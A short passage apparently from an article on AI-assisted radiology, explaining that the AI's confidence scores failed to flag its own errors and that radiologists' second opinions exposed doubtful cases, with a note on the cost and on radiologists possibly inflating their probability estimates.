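The study also shows a weakness in delegating cases by the AI's confidence. Whenever the AI was wrong on its own, its confidence was 10 out of 10, so a rule that sent only low-confidence cases to a radiologist would have left all of those mistakes with the AI. The radiologists' answers lowered its average confidence in its wrong predictions to 6.7, compared with 8.4 in its correct ones. A second opinion can therefore reveal doubtful cases that the AI's own score does not.

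That second opinion takes a radiologist's time on every scan, so this arrangement saves no work. It makes most sense where errors have serious consequences and the AI's confidence poorly predicts its mistakes. Radiologists might also change their answers once they know a formula will process them. Agarwal and colleagues point out this risk for any system that asks people for a probability and then makes the decision itself. A radiologist who thinks a tumour is 70% likely, and expects the formula to discount that figure, could enter 95% instead.
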